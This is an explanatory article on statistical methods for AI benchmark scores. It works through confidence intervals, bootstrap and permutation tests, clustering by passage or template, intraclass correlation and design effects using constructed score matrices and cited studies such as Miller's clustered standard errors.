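# Effective sample size and significance tests for AI benchmark scores with correlated items and repeated samples

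## The score matrix and the tests applied to it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do, and they usually report a single number, such as the percentage of questions that a language model answered correctly. That number is calculated from a matrix of scores, with a row for each item and a column for each run. A run is one attempt at every item. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next.

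Readers of benchmark results mostly want to know how much a score would change on a fresh set of similar items, and whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. The usual statistical tools can answer both questions, but they require the number of independent observations. This is hard to determine in benchmark data because items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, many variants of one template, or a batch of tasks from one code repository. A model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it, so a thousand clustered scores hold less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

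NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says in its *New Report* (February 2026) that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions or get the uncertainty wrong. In *evalci*, a paper about a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a published table of nine models on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even though the calculation ignored clusters and treated every question as independent.

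### Eighteen answers

The matrix below shows invented scores for one model on six items, three about each of two passages. The model attempted each item three times. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Passage | Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
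| Second | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Second | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Nine of the eighteen answers are correct, so the mean score is 0.5.

The variance measures how widely the item scores scatter around that mean. The squared differences between each item score and 0.5 add up to 0.611, and dividing this by one less than the number of items gives a variance of 0.122. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.35, and is on the same scale as the scores.

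The standard error is also a standard deviation, but of the mean score rather than of single items. Imagine writing a great many six-item benchmarks of the same kind and scoring the model on each. The means would differ from one benchmark to the next, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those means. Nobody carries out this experiment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gets round the difficulty by treating the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If the draws are independent, one benchmark is enough to estimate the standard error:

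standard error = √(variance of the item scores / number of items) = √(0.122 / 6) = 0.143

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, in this case from 0.22 to 0.78. (With only six items the multiplier 1.96 is too small, but it will do for illustration.)

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval is its intended coverage, the proportion of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. Checking coverage directly requires knowing the true value, so statisticians use simulation. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) reports 2,000 simulations of a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 on 200 inputs with five runs each. With a suitable method, 95.2% of the intervals contained 0.70. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that coverage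 is a property of a long series of intervals from valid models. This doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the 95% figure is meaningless if the statistical model behind the intervals is wrong.

Independence is the model's assumption most likely to be wrong here. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In the matrix, all three items on the first passage score above 0.5 and all three on the second score below it. This pattern suggests positive correlation within a passage, though with only two passages it could also be chance. Dividing the variance by the number of items works when items are uncorrelated, because an unusually high score on one item tends to offset an unusually low score on another. Scores on positively correlated items tend to be high or low together, so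 they offset each other less.

Repeated answers to one question are also not independent draws, so Miller rejects pooling them. An analyst who ignored the rows and treated the matrix as eighteen separate answers would get a standard error of 0.12 rather than 0.14.

### The bootstrap: redrawing items

Bradley Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a way to estimate the uncertainty of almost any statistic without a special formula. The idea is to let the observed sample stand in for the population and draw new samples from it. For the matrix above the procedure goes like this:

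1. Draw six items at random from the six, with replacement, so that some items may turn up twice and others not at all. Each item brings its three runs along.
2. Compute the mean score of the redrawn matrix. If the draw happens to be items 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6, it contains 11 correct answers out of 18 and the mean is 0.61.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000. The standard deviation of the resulting means is the bootstrap standard error, and the range that holds their middle 95% is the percentile interval.

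Six items allow only 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of draws, so a computer can go through them all. This gives a standard error of 0.130 and an interval of 0.22 to 0.78.

The bootstrap figure is slightly lower than the 0.143 from the formula. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that the bootstrap standard error for a mean of n observations is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.91 for six items. The difference is negligible when a thousand items are resampled, but n is the number of units resampled, and even a large benchmark may have few of them.

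Efron set out the bootstrap for a random sample from a single distribution, so step 1 requires the items to be independent units. An independent unit is the smallest piece of data that an analyst can treat as drawn separately from the rest. Hesterberg's general rule is that analysts should normally resample in the same way as the real sample was drawn. Whoever wrote the six items picked two passages and wrote three questions on each, rather than picking the items one at a time. A new benchmark made this way would have two new passages, perhaps both easy, whereas the bootstrap resamples single questions from the same two passages.

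The difference is large even in this small example. If easy passages like the first and hard ones like the second are equally common, one benchmark in four would consist of two easy passages and score about 0.78. Redrawing single items gives a score of 0.78 or more less than 3% of the time.

### The permutation test: swapping two models

Now let a second model, B, answer the same six items three times each. Call the first model A.

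| Item | A: correct of 3 | B: correct of 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Model A has nine correct answers and model B has four, a difference of 0.28 in mean score. Both models answer the same questions, so it makes sense to compare them item by item. Miller shows that when two models tend to agree on which questions are hard, the paired differences are less noisy than a comparison of the two averages.

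A permutation test assesses whether chance alone could have produced the gap. Its null hypothesis is that the names "A" and "B" make no difference, so on each item, either of the two results was equally likely to end up in A's column. Swapping the two results changes the sign of that item's difference. With six items there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of swaps, including no swaps, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. The test compares the observed gap with the gaps from all 64.

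The total is 7 if every difference favours A, and 5 if exactly one of the five differences of size 1 favours B instead. Every other pattern gives less than 5. So six patterns favour A by at least as much as the real data, and by symmetry six favour B by at least as much. The p-value is therefore 12/64, or about 0.19.

Twelve patterns in 64 give a p-value of 0.19, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the gap is not significant. Greenland and colleagues define a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true, so 0.19 is not the probability that the two models are equally good. The null hypothesis is only one of those assumptions, and a small p-value may mean that it or another assumption is false.

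Software follows the same steps on larger tables. The library that Chandrahas describes tries every pattern of signs for up to 12 items and a random sample of patterns for more. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, found a shortcut that computes the exact p-value for statistics such as a difference in accuracy, taking about a tenth of a second on 10,000 sentences.

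The test requires exchangeable labels. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) state the condition in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*: under the null hypothesis, either member of a pair could equally well have come from either source. This is a stronger condition than equal average scores. The test also requires each item's coin toss to be independent of the others, since otherwise the 64 patterns are not equally likely. Zmigrod and colleagues state this as an assumption of independence between entries. Items that share a passage can violate this assumption. If A happens to know the subject of the first passage and B the subject of the second, the first three differences will tend to share one sign and the last three the other, so the test treats what are in effect two tosses as six.

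### Copying the items

As an extreme example of the problem, copying every row of the matrix, answers included, gives twelve items instead of six. No model has answered anything new. Model A still scores 0.5, and model B still trails by 0.28.

The bootstrap standard error nevertheless falls from 0.130 to 0.092, because the procedure treats the twelve items as independent. With c copies of each item it falls by a factor of √c, so a hundred copies reduce it to 0.013 and shrink the interval to roughly 0.47 to 0.53. Duplication also distorts the permutation test. With twelve items there are 4,096 patterns of swaps, and 116 of them give a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so the p-value drops from 0.19 to 0.03. Anyone using the 0.05 cut-off would now conclude that A beats B, only because the items were duplicated.

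The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, but the number of units is wrong. As Miller notes, a cluster of perfectly correlated items acts as a single observation.

Questions built from the same template can produce nearly identical rows in the score matrix. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that lies between clusters of questions with the same rule, averaged 0.90. The benchmark therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent questions, roughly one for every forty it contains. That is too few to distinguish three leading models that scored within one point of each other.

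Clustering does not always have this large an effect. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, ranks models using 1,200 paired comparisons, six from each of 200 contexts. For four models, resampling whole contexts instead of individual pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27%, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The size of the effect therefore has to be estimated from the data, since it can't be inferred from the number of items.

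The same problem arises in genetics. Efron (2009), *Are a Set of Microarrays Independent of Each Other?*, studies a matrix of 20,426 genes measured on 63 microarrays, chips that record how active each gene is in one person's sample. The usual permutation and bootstrap methods assume that the arrays are independent, which Efron had reason to doubt. Because the genes were correlated with one another, the 20,426 pairs of measurements from two of the arrays gave no more information about the correlation between those arrays than 17 independent pairs would have. Efron's theorems concern correlations rather than average scores, so his numbers do not carry over to benchmarks unchanged.

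### A larger example

Six items are too few for most of what follows, so the later calculations use a bigger matrix. It too is constructed, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to check. The benchmark has 10 templates, each a question with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gives 10 items per template, and a model answers each item 16 times. That makes 100 items and 1,600 answers, with a mean score of 0.6. The variance of a single answer has three parts:

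| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Between templates | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Between items of one template | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Between runs of one item | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The mean determines the total variance, because any score that is either 0 or 1 and has a mean of 0.6 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The example specifies how this total is divided. Some templates are much easier for the model than others, items from the same template closely resemble each other, and half of the variance comes from the model's inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same item.

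The constructed matrix resembles real evaluation data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied draws from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Each draw had 10 templates, 10 variants per template and 16 attempts per variant. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success rates between variants, the same share as in the constructed matrix (0.09 out of 0.12).

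The benchmark has only ten templates, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. Treating all 1,600 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24 / 1,600) = 0.012 and a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.62, but the mean score on another ten templates could easily fall well outside that interval.

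## Deciding what the score is meant to speak for

Anyone who repeats the measurement on the constructed benchmark will get a slightly different mean, and how much it differs depends on what they change. They could rerun the model on the same items, put new names and numbers into the ten templates, or write ten new templates. Each option tests a different claim about the model and has its own standard error.

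### Three claims about one score

Every answer's score is the overall mean plus three deviations: one due to the template, one due to the item and one due to the run. All answers from one template share the same template deviation. The 1,600 answers therefore contain only 10 template deviations, along with 100 item deviations and 1,600 run deviations. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so for G templates, V items per template and K runs of each item:

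variance of the mean = (between-template variance)/G + (between-item variance)/(GV) + (between-run variance)/(GVK)

In the example, the variance is 0.09/10 + 0.03/100 + 0.12/1,600, or 0.009 + 0.0003 + 0.000075. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points.

A claim about new templates needs all three variance terms, because new templates would bring new items and new runs. In a narrower claim, some of these stay the same from one repeat of the evaluation to the next, so they add no variance and their terms drop out.

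| The claim is about | Terms that remain | Independent unit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 items | Run | One answer | 0.9 points |
| New items from the same ten templates | Item, run | Item | 1.9 points |
| New templates of the same kind | Template, item, run | Template | 9.7 points |

Treating all 1,600 answers as independent gave a standard error of 1.2 points, which is wrong for all three claims. It is too large for a claim about the same 100 items, because it includes differences between items that would not change. It is too small by a factor of eight for a claim about new templates.

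Collecting more data does little to reduce the standard error for the widest claim unless the data include new templates. Even with unlimited items and runs from these ten templates, the standard error would be 9.5 points, because the template term would remain. Qiu makes the same calculation for GSM-Symbolic and finds that doubling the problems per template from 5 to 10 reduces the score's standard deviation by only about 2%.

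### Fixed benchmark or sample

Evaluators disagree about which of these claims a benchmark can support. Some treat the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. Benchmark builders write the questions they can think of or collect the ones they can find, and hardly any of them sample at random. The 100 items did not come from a master list, and Miller's super-population is hypothetical. The fixed view also suits some practical jobs, such as when a developer reruns the same test suite after every update to a model to see whether the score on that suite has changed.

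Someone who takes this view can't claim that the model is good at mathematics, or that its lead would hold on other questions. They also have to be careful with significance tests, because only the run term remains and enough runs will make any real gap significant, however small. Suppose two models both have the run variance of the example and differ by two points. With 16 runs of each item, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points and the gap is not significant. With 64 runs, the standard error is 0.6 points and the gap is significant, but the evidence still concerns only the same 100 questions from ten templates.

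The argument for treating the items as a sample is that readers rarely care about those particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes a benchmark as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions, and a score as dependable only to the extent that it generalises to that universe. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, likewise treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical population. It runs each task three times and includes the variance between tasks and between runs in its standard error.

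The broader claim requires stronger assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the conditions that must hold before the error on a test set can be used to estimate the expected error in a population. One condition is that the evaluation data are independent of the models, which fails if developers trained on the test questions. The standard error also covers only random variation in which items were drawn, not any systematic gap in what the authors chose to write. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech. Its estimates can be precise and still miss part of the subject. So even the 9.7 points apply only to templates that the same authors might have written in the same way, not to mathematics in general.

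Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two targets separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication. As ExecutiveGov summarises them, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar ones. Reporting both figures removes much of the disagreement, but generalized accuracy is the relevant figure for a claim that one model is more capable than another.

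An intermediate case is a benchmark whose templates are sampled from a finite bank. Survey statisticians then multiply the between-template term by the fraction of the bank left undrawn. If the example's ten templates came from a bank of 100 and the claim is about that bank, the standard error is 9.2 points. With a bank of 12, it is 4.3 points. With a bank of ten, every template has been drawn, so the between-template term is zero and the standard error is 1.9 points, the same as for new items from the same templates.

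Qiu predicted how much the spread of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, would grow when a 40-task test used fewer repositories. Without this correction, the predictions were 25 to 35% too high.

### Passage, template or seed question

Items often nest at several levels. For a claim about new material, the general rule is to cluster at the highest level that someone rebuilding the benchmark would sample again. For a reading test with new passages, this is the passage. For a test that asks the same questions in several languages, it is the question together with all its translations, which is how Miller treats them.

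The number of independent units can therefore be much smaller than the number of items. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) presents 30,000 question-answer pairs, made by filling in each of 1,500 templates 20 times. The templates are 100 problems, each in 15 languages, so the dataset has 100 independent units for a claim about new mathematics problems.

Qiu ran into a less obvious version of this. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates, but they were made from only 100 original problems, called seed questions. Every seed question has a standard template and a harder one, and half have a third. Qiu wanted to estimate the intraclass correlation on pilot data and test it on separate data, but at first split the templates without regard to their seeds. As a result, most of the seed questions in the pilot data also appeared in the test data under another template.

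Splitting by seed question barely changed the intraclass correlation for ordinary accuracy, from 0.73 to 0.74. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, it fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Some of that fall may be because the new pilot also had fewer distinct questions (15 rather than about 35). Splitting by seed is still safer, and it requires only a column of labels.

*ASyMOB* (2025), a symbolic mathematics benchmark with many variants of 100 seed questions, argues that a purely seed-level analysis is too conservative because the variants are distinct problems and add some information. Its alternative is to adjust for question difficulty and model strength, then measure the correlation that remains within seeds.

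The objection is correct if "seed-level analysis" means counting each seed as a single observation regardless of the data. A clustered standard error instead uses the correlation present in the data, and if variants of one seed were uncorrelated, it would give the same answer, on average, as treating them as independent. Adjusting for difficulty is also a problem when the claim is about new seeds, because a new set might contain more hard seeds and the standard error should include that uncertainty. *ASyMOB*'s adjustment makes more sense for comparing models on the same seeds, where shared difficulty largely cancels.

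Analysts should choose the level before anyone looks at the results, because an analyst with several standard errors to choose from may prefer the smallest. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) includes the unit of analysis among the things to define at the design stage.

### Subject and difficulty

Scores should be clustered by source, such as passage, template or repository, because the designers could have picked other sources. Subject and difficulty also predict scores, but they are composition variables, which the design fixes, so they are not a reason to cluster. For example, geometry questions may be harder than algebra questions, so that scores within each subject are correlated, but a new edition of the benchmark would contain both subjects in the same proportions.

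Economists have the same problem. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) ask why researchers cluster by state but not by gender, although both can predict the outcome. One justification the paper gives for clustering is that the population contains clusters missing from the sample. A survey of a few states leaves most states out, whereas any reasonable sample of people includes both men and women.

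Fixing the composition reduces the standard error. Suppose five of the example's templates are easy, with an average score of 0.8, and five are hard, with an average of 0.4. The difference between the two levels accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09 between-template variance. If every future version would also have five of each, only the remaining 0.05 belongs in the formula, and the standard error for new templates falls from 9.7 to 7.3 points. Clustering by difficulty level would instead treat "easy" and "hard" as two random draws from a population of difficulty levels. The design effect formula can fit such groupings well, as Qiu found with subjects and levels in MATH-500, so a good fit does not show that a label is a source.

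Repositories can be treated as a fixed mix or as a sample of sources, depending on the claim. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how far leaderboards overstate the winner's score, tried both on variants of SWE-bench. Its conclusions held when it resampled tasks within each repository, which suits a fixed mix. When it reweighted all the tasks from a repository together, which suits a sample of sources, the group of leading models changed on some variants. In another test, clustering by three categories of issue reduced the leader's probability of ranking first from 94.3% to 75.5%. The three categories look more like a fixed mix than a sample of sources, and if so, the lower figure overstates the doubt about the leader.

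*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) clusters one benchmark by subject as a sensitivity check, but states that it is not claiming the subjects are a random sample of all possible fields. The standard error for the top-ranked model rose by only 3%, from 0.00402 to 0.00414. Reporting such a check is reasonable as long as readers know that it changes the population the score refers to.

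### Prompt wording and judges

The nested formula leaves out some choices that affect every item at once. An evaluator has to choose a wording for the instructions, and if the answers are free text, another language model often judges whether they are acceptable. These factors are crossed with the items rather than nested within them, because the same wording is used for all 100 items.

Each wording affects every item, so the variance due to wording shrinks only as the number of wordings grows. Suppose that changing the wording shifts the example's mean score with a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 0.0004). For a claim about the same 100 items under any reasonable wording, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.2 points, and extra runs with the same wording cannot bring it below 2. Spreading the existing runs over five wordings would reduce it to about 1.2, if each wording affects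 all items alike.

Messing measured these sources with a crossed design. Four models each answered 36 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Removing three refusals left 141 request-response pairs, which served as the items. Three judge models then classified every item as safe or unsafe under each combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is), with eight repeats per combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12 in total.

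The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular items. Prompt wording accounted for 4% and temperature for less than 5%. The usual standard error, computed from a single configuration, was 43% too small, and its 95% intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources of variance. Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 39%, while relying on a single judge would increase it by 106%.

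These percentages are specific to the experiment. The judges called 94% of the items safe, and under a statistical model better suited to such lopsided data, the share of the variance from judges' disagreement about items rises from 44% to 87%. The figure for prompt wording is a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases. The 141 items also come from 36 requests, with up to four items per request, and Messing's variance formula has a term for the hazard category but none for the shared request.

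Messing reports that the usual standard error for MMLU is 57% too small when compared with one that also includes variation between the models under test. That variation is irrelevant to someone interested in one particular model, and the ordinary intervals still had 93% coverage for each model's own average. The 57% is therefore not a general correction factor for MMLU scores.

Messing treats a factor as a sample if there is a population to draw it from. Items and wordings are random because the benchmark could have used others. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed because researchers pick them deliberately. Messing recommends reporting how sensitive the result is to these fixed choices. A score from one judge can therefore support a claim about the answers as that judge rates them. To say that the answers are safe, an evaluator needs evidence from other judges or from people. *L2-Bench*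 does not include uncertainty about its judge in its intervals and leaves this to future work.

### Reclustering as a check

Sometimes the level of clustering makes almost no difference. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. For each of 880 items, it compared a judge's self-agreement across two wordings with its self-agreement when an identical prompt was repeated. The difference is the agreement lost to rewording.

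Bellibatlu and colleagues compute their main intervals by resampling items, but some items share a source. The 250 relevance items come from 50 search topics, the 250 coherence items from 92 documents, the 250 factuality items from 125 question records, and the 130 preference items from 68 questions. They repeated the analysis by resampling whole source records instead. Averages moved by no more than 0.001, intervals widened by no more than 0.002, and none of the conclusions changed.

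A likely reason is that the drop in agreement from rewording is a difference within an item. A difficult topic lowers a judge's agreement both across wordings and with itself, so much of its effect cancels. That doesn't happen with an average score, so the JudgeSense result doesn't justify ignoring clusters there. *SameFact* (2026), which studies how models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, also found its main results stable when it resampled 43 families of templates instead of individual pairs.

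This check depends on correct source labels. An earlier version of the JudgeSense analysis inferred source records from item names and wrongly treated the factuality and preference items as having no shared sources. As a result, the "source-clustered" intervals for those two tasks were identical to the item-clustered ones. The script now reads the record identifier and stops if it can't find one.

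The choice of unit mattered much more for the judges. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and models from the same vendor have similar training. Clustering by vendor made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as treating the judges as independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard 0.02 as the smallest meaningful effect. The average loss from rewording exceeds that on all four tasks for these 25 judges, but they could establish this for judges from vendors in general only on coherence and factuality.

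## Effective sample size when items share a passage or template

The constructed benchmark has 100 items and a standard error of 9.7 points for new templates. With 100 independent items and the same spread of scores, the standard error would be 3.6 points. Survey statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the correlated ones.

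### The design effect

Start with one template and its V items. Each item score has variance σ², and any two of the scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains the V separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of different items. There are V(V − 1) such pairs, so:

variance of the sum = Vσ² + V(V − 1)ρσ² = Vσ² × [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

With G independent templates of V items each, the mean is the total of all the scores divided by GV, which gives:

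variance of the mean = σ²/(GV) × [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

Without the bracket, this is the ordinary formula for independent items. The bracket is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined in 1965 as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens a confidence interval by about 22.5%.

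The correlation ρ between two items from the same template is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. The two items share only the template's deviation from the overall mean, so their covariance is the between-template variance. Dividing this by the total variance gives ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. In the constructed benchmark, each item score averages 16 runs and has a variance of 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.12/16 = 0.1275. The ICC is 0.09/0.1275 = 0.71, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.71, or about 7.4. The effective sample size of the 100 items is therefore about 14.

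As V grows, the effective size approaches a limit of G/ρ, which is 14.2 here. Enevoldsen and colleagues report a similar limit in their multilingual mathematics benchmark. With 100 templates, one model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that error would take 400 templates.

An effective sample size also needs a unit, such as single answers or items. The 100 items give the same precision as 14 independent items with 16 runs each. The 1,600 answers give the same precision as about 26 independent single answers, which is the variance of a single answer (0.24) divided by the squared standard error (0.009375). The second figure is larger because a single answer has almost twice the variance of an item score. Both figures describe the same standard error of 9.7 points.

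The effective sample size of 26 also follows from the correlations between pairs of answers. Each answer shares its template with 159 others. Of these, 15 are answers to the same item, with a correlation of 0.12/0.24 = 0.5, and 144 are answers to the template's other items, with a correlation of 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 + 144 × 0.375 = 62.5, so the effective sample size is 1,600/62.5 = 25.6.

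### Estimating the intraclass correlation

With real data the variances are unknown, and analysts usually estimate the ICC by one-way analysis of variance. For clusters of equal size V the steps are:

1. Compute the average score of each cluster, take the variance of these averages and multiply it by V. This is the between-cluster mean square, MSB.
2. Compute the variance of the scores inside each cluster and average it over the clusters. This is the within-cluster mean square, MSW.
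3. Combine them: ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (V − 1) × MSW).

Subtracting MSW is necessary because chance differences in which items each cluster contains would make cluster averages differ even if all clusters were equally hard. On average, MSB equals the within-cluster variance plus V times the between-cluster variance, so subtracting MSW leaves V times the between-cluster variance. The denominator is V times the total variance. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies this formula to automatic answer checkers to see whether their errors cluster among answers to the same prompt.

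In the six-item matrix, the two passages have average scores of 0.78 and 0.22. The variance of these averages is 0.154, and multiplying it by the three items per passage gives a between-passage mean square (MSB) of 0.463. The variance within each passage is 0.037. The ICC is therefore (0.463 − 0.037) / (0.463 + 2 × 0.037) = 0.79, which gives a design effect of 2.6 and an effective sample size of about 2.3 items.

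Some software prints only the ratio F = MSB/MSW, which is 12.5 here. You can still calculate the ICC as (F − 1)/(F − 1 + V). *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*, a medical study of 20 hospitals, gives an equivalent formula.

An ICC estimate from two passages is nearly useless, and even one from a moderate number of clusters can be very uncertain. Qiu estimated the ICC of pass@16 from 15 seed questions at a time, and 90% of the estimates fell between 0.00 and 0.61. The formula can give a negative number when cluster averages differ less than expected by chance. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero to avoid claiming extra precision based on noise.

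### Small correlations in large clusters

Even an ICC of 0.01 can matter when clusters are large, because the design effect multiplies the ICC by the cluster size. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that in medical trials, an ICC this small increases standard errors by a factor of 1.04 when each cluster has 10 members, 1.41 when it has 100 and 3.3 when it has 1,000. A cluster with this ICC never provides more information than 100 independent observations, however large it is.

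MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, an average of 859 per subject. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) computed the ICC of the score difference between neighbouring models in the benchmark's top ten. The median ICC was only 0.0010, but it produced a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

MMLU-Pro's subjects are fixed, so these design effects matter only for claims about other subjects. The same arithmetic applies when items share an actual source, such as a repository. If a benchmark takes hundreds of tasks from each of a few repositories, correlation between tasks from the same repository can greatly reduce its precision, even if a significance test on a small pilot would miss that correlation.

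### Clusters of unequal size

Passages rarely have the same number of questions. A cluster with m items contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so large clusters contribute far more than their share of the covariance. Repeating the derivation with different sizes gives the same design effect, except that a size-weighted average replaces V:

size-weighted average = (sum of the squared cluster sizes) / (sum of the cluster sizes)

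The size-weighted average is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen item belongs to. Suppose that five of the example's templates had 2 items each and the other five had 18. The plain average would still be 10, but the size-weighted average would be 1,640/100 = 16.4. The design effect would rise from 7.4 to 11.9, and the effective sample size of the 100 items would fall from about 14 to about 8.

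*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for planners who don't yet know every cluster's size. The size-weighted average cluster size equals the plain average times (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. The plain average is a reasonable approximation when the sizes are similar. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, simulated clusters of 1 to 16 members and found that using the plain average made the predicted standard deviation 29% too small, while the prediction from the size-weighted average was almost exactly right.

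This correction assumes that cluster size is unrelated to the scores. Noonan also examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, and the questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores. According to the formula, clustering would multiply the standard deviation of an estimated cut-off by 5.55, but resampling whole questions gave 4.46.

When cluster size and score are related, analysts also have to decide whether to weight items or clusters equally, because the two averages estimate different things. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the leading model scores 77.4% when questions are weighted equally and 75.9% when rules are weighted equally.

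### Miller's clustered standard error

An analyst who has the full set of scores doesn't need to estimate an ICC at all. Miller recommends a formula that economists and other social scientists use:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, which treats the n questions as independent, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. Each product is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the mean and negative if they lie on opposite sides. We divide by n² because the mean is the sum of the scores divided by n.

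The formula is derived in the same way as the design effect, but with the observed products in place of ρσ². It therefore allows clusters of any size and a correlation that differs from one cluster to another.

In the six-item matrix, the deviations from the mean are +0.5, +0.17 and +0.17 for the first passage and −0.17, −0.5 and −0.17 for the second. Every product within a passage is positive, and the products add up to 0.78. Dividing by 36 gives 0.022. Adding the squared ordinary standard error, 0.020, and taking the square root gives about 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary formula.

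Even the clustered formula's 0.20 is too low. Treating each passage's average as one observation gives 0.28. The gap arises mostly because the clustered formula doesn't correct for estimating the mean from only two passages. That correction is negligible with hundreds of passages.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table below follow from Miller's figures. The ratio of the standard errors is the square root of the design effect, so the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of that ratio. For DROP this is 9,622/3.05², or roughly 1,030.

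| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective size | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth about a third as many independent ones.

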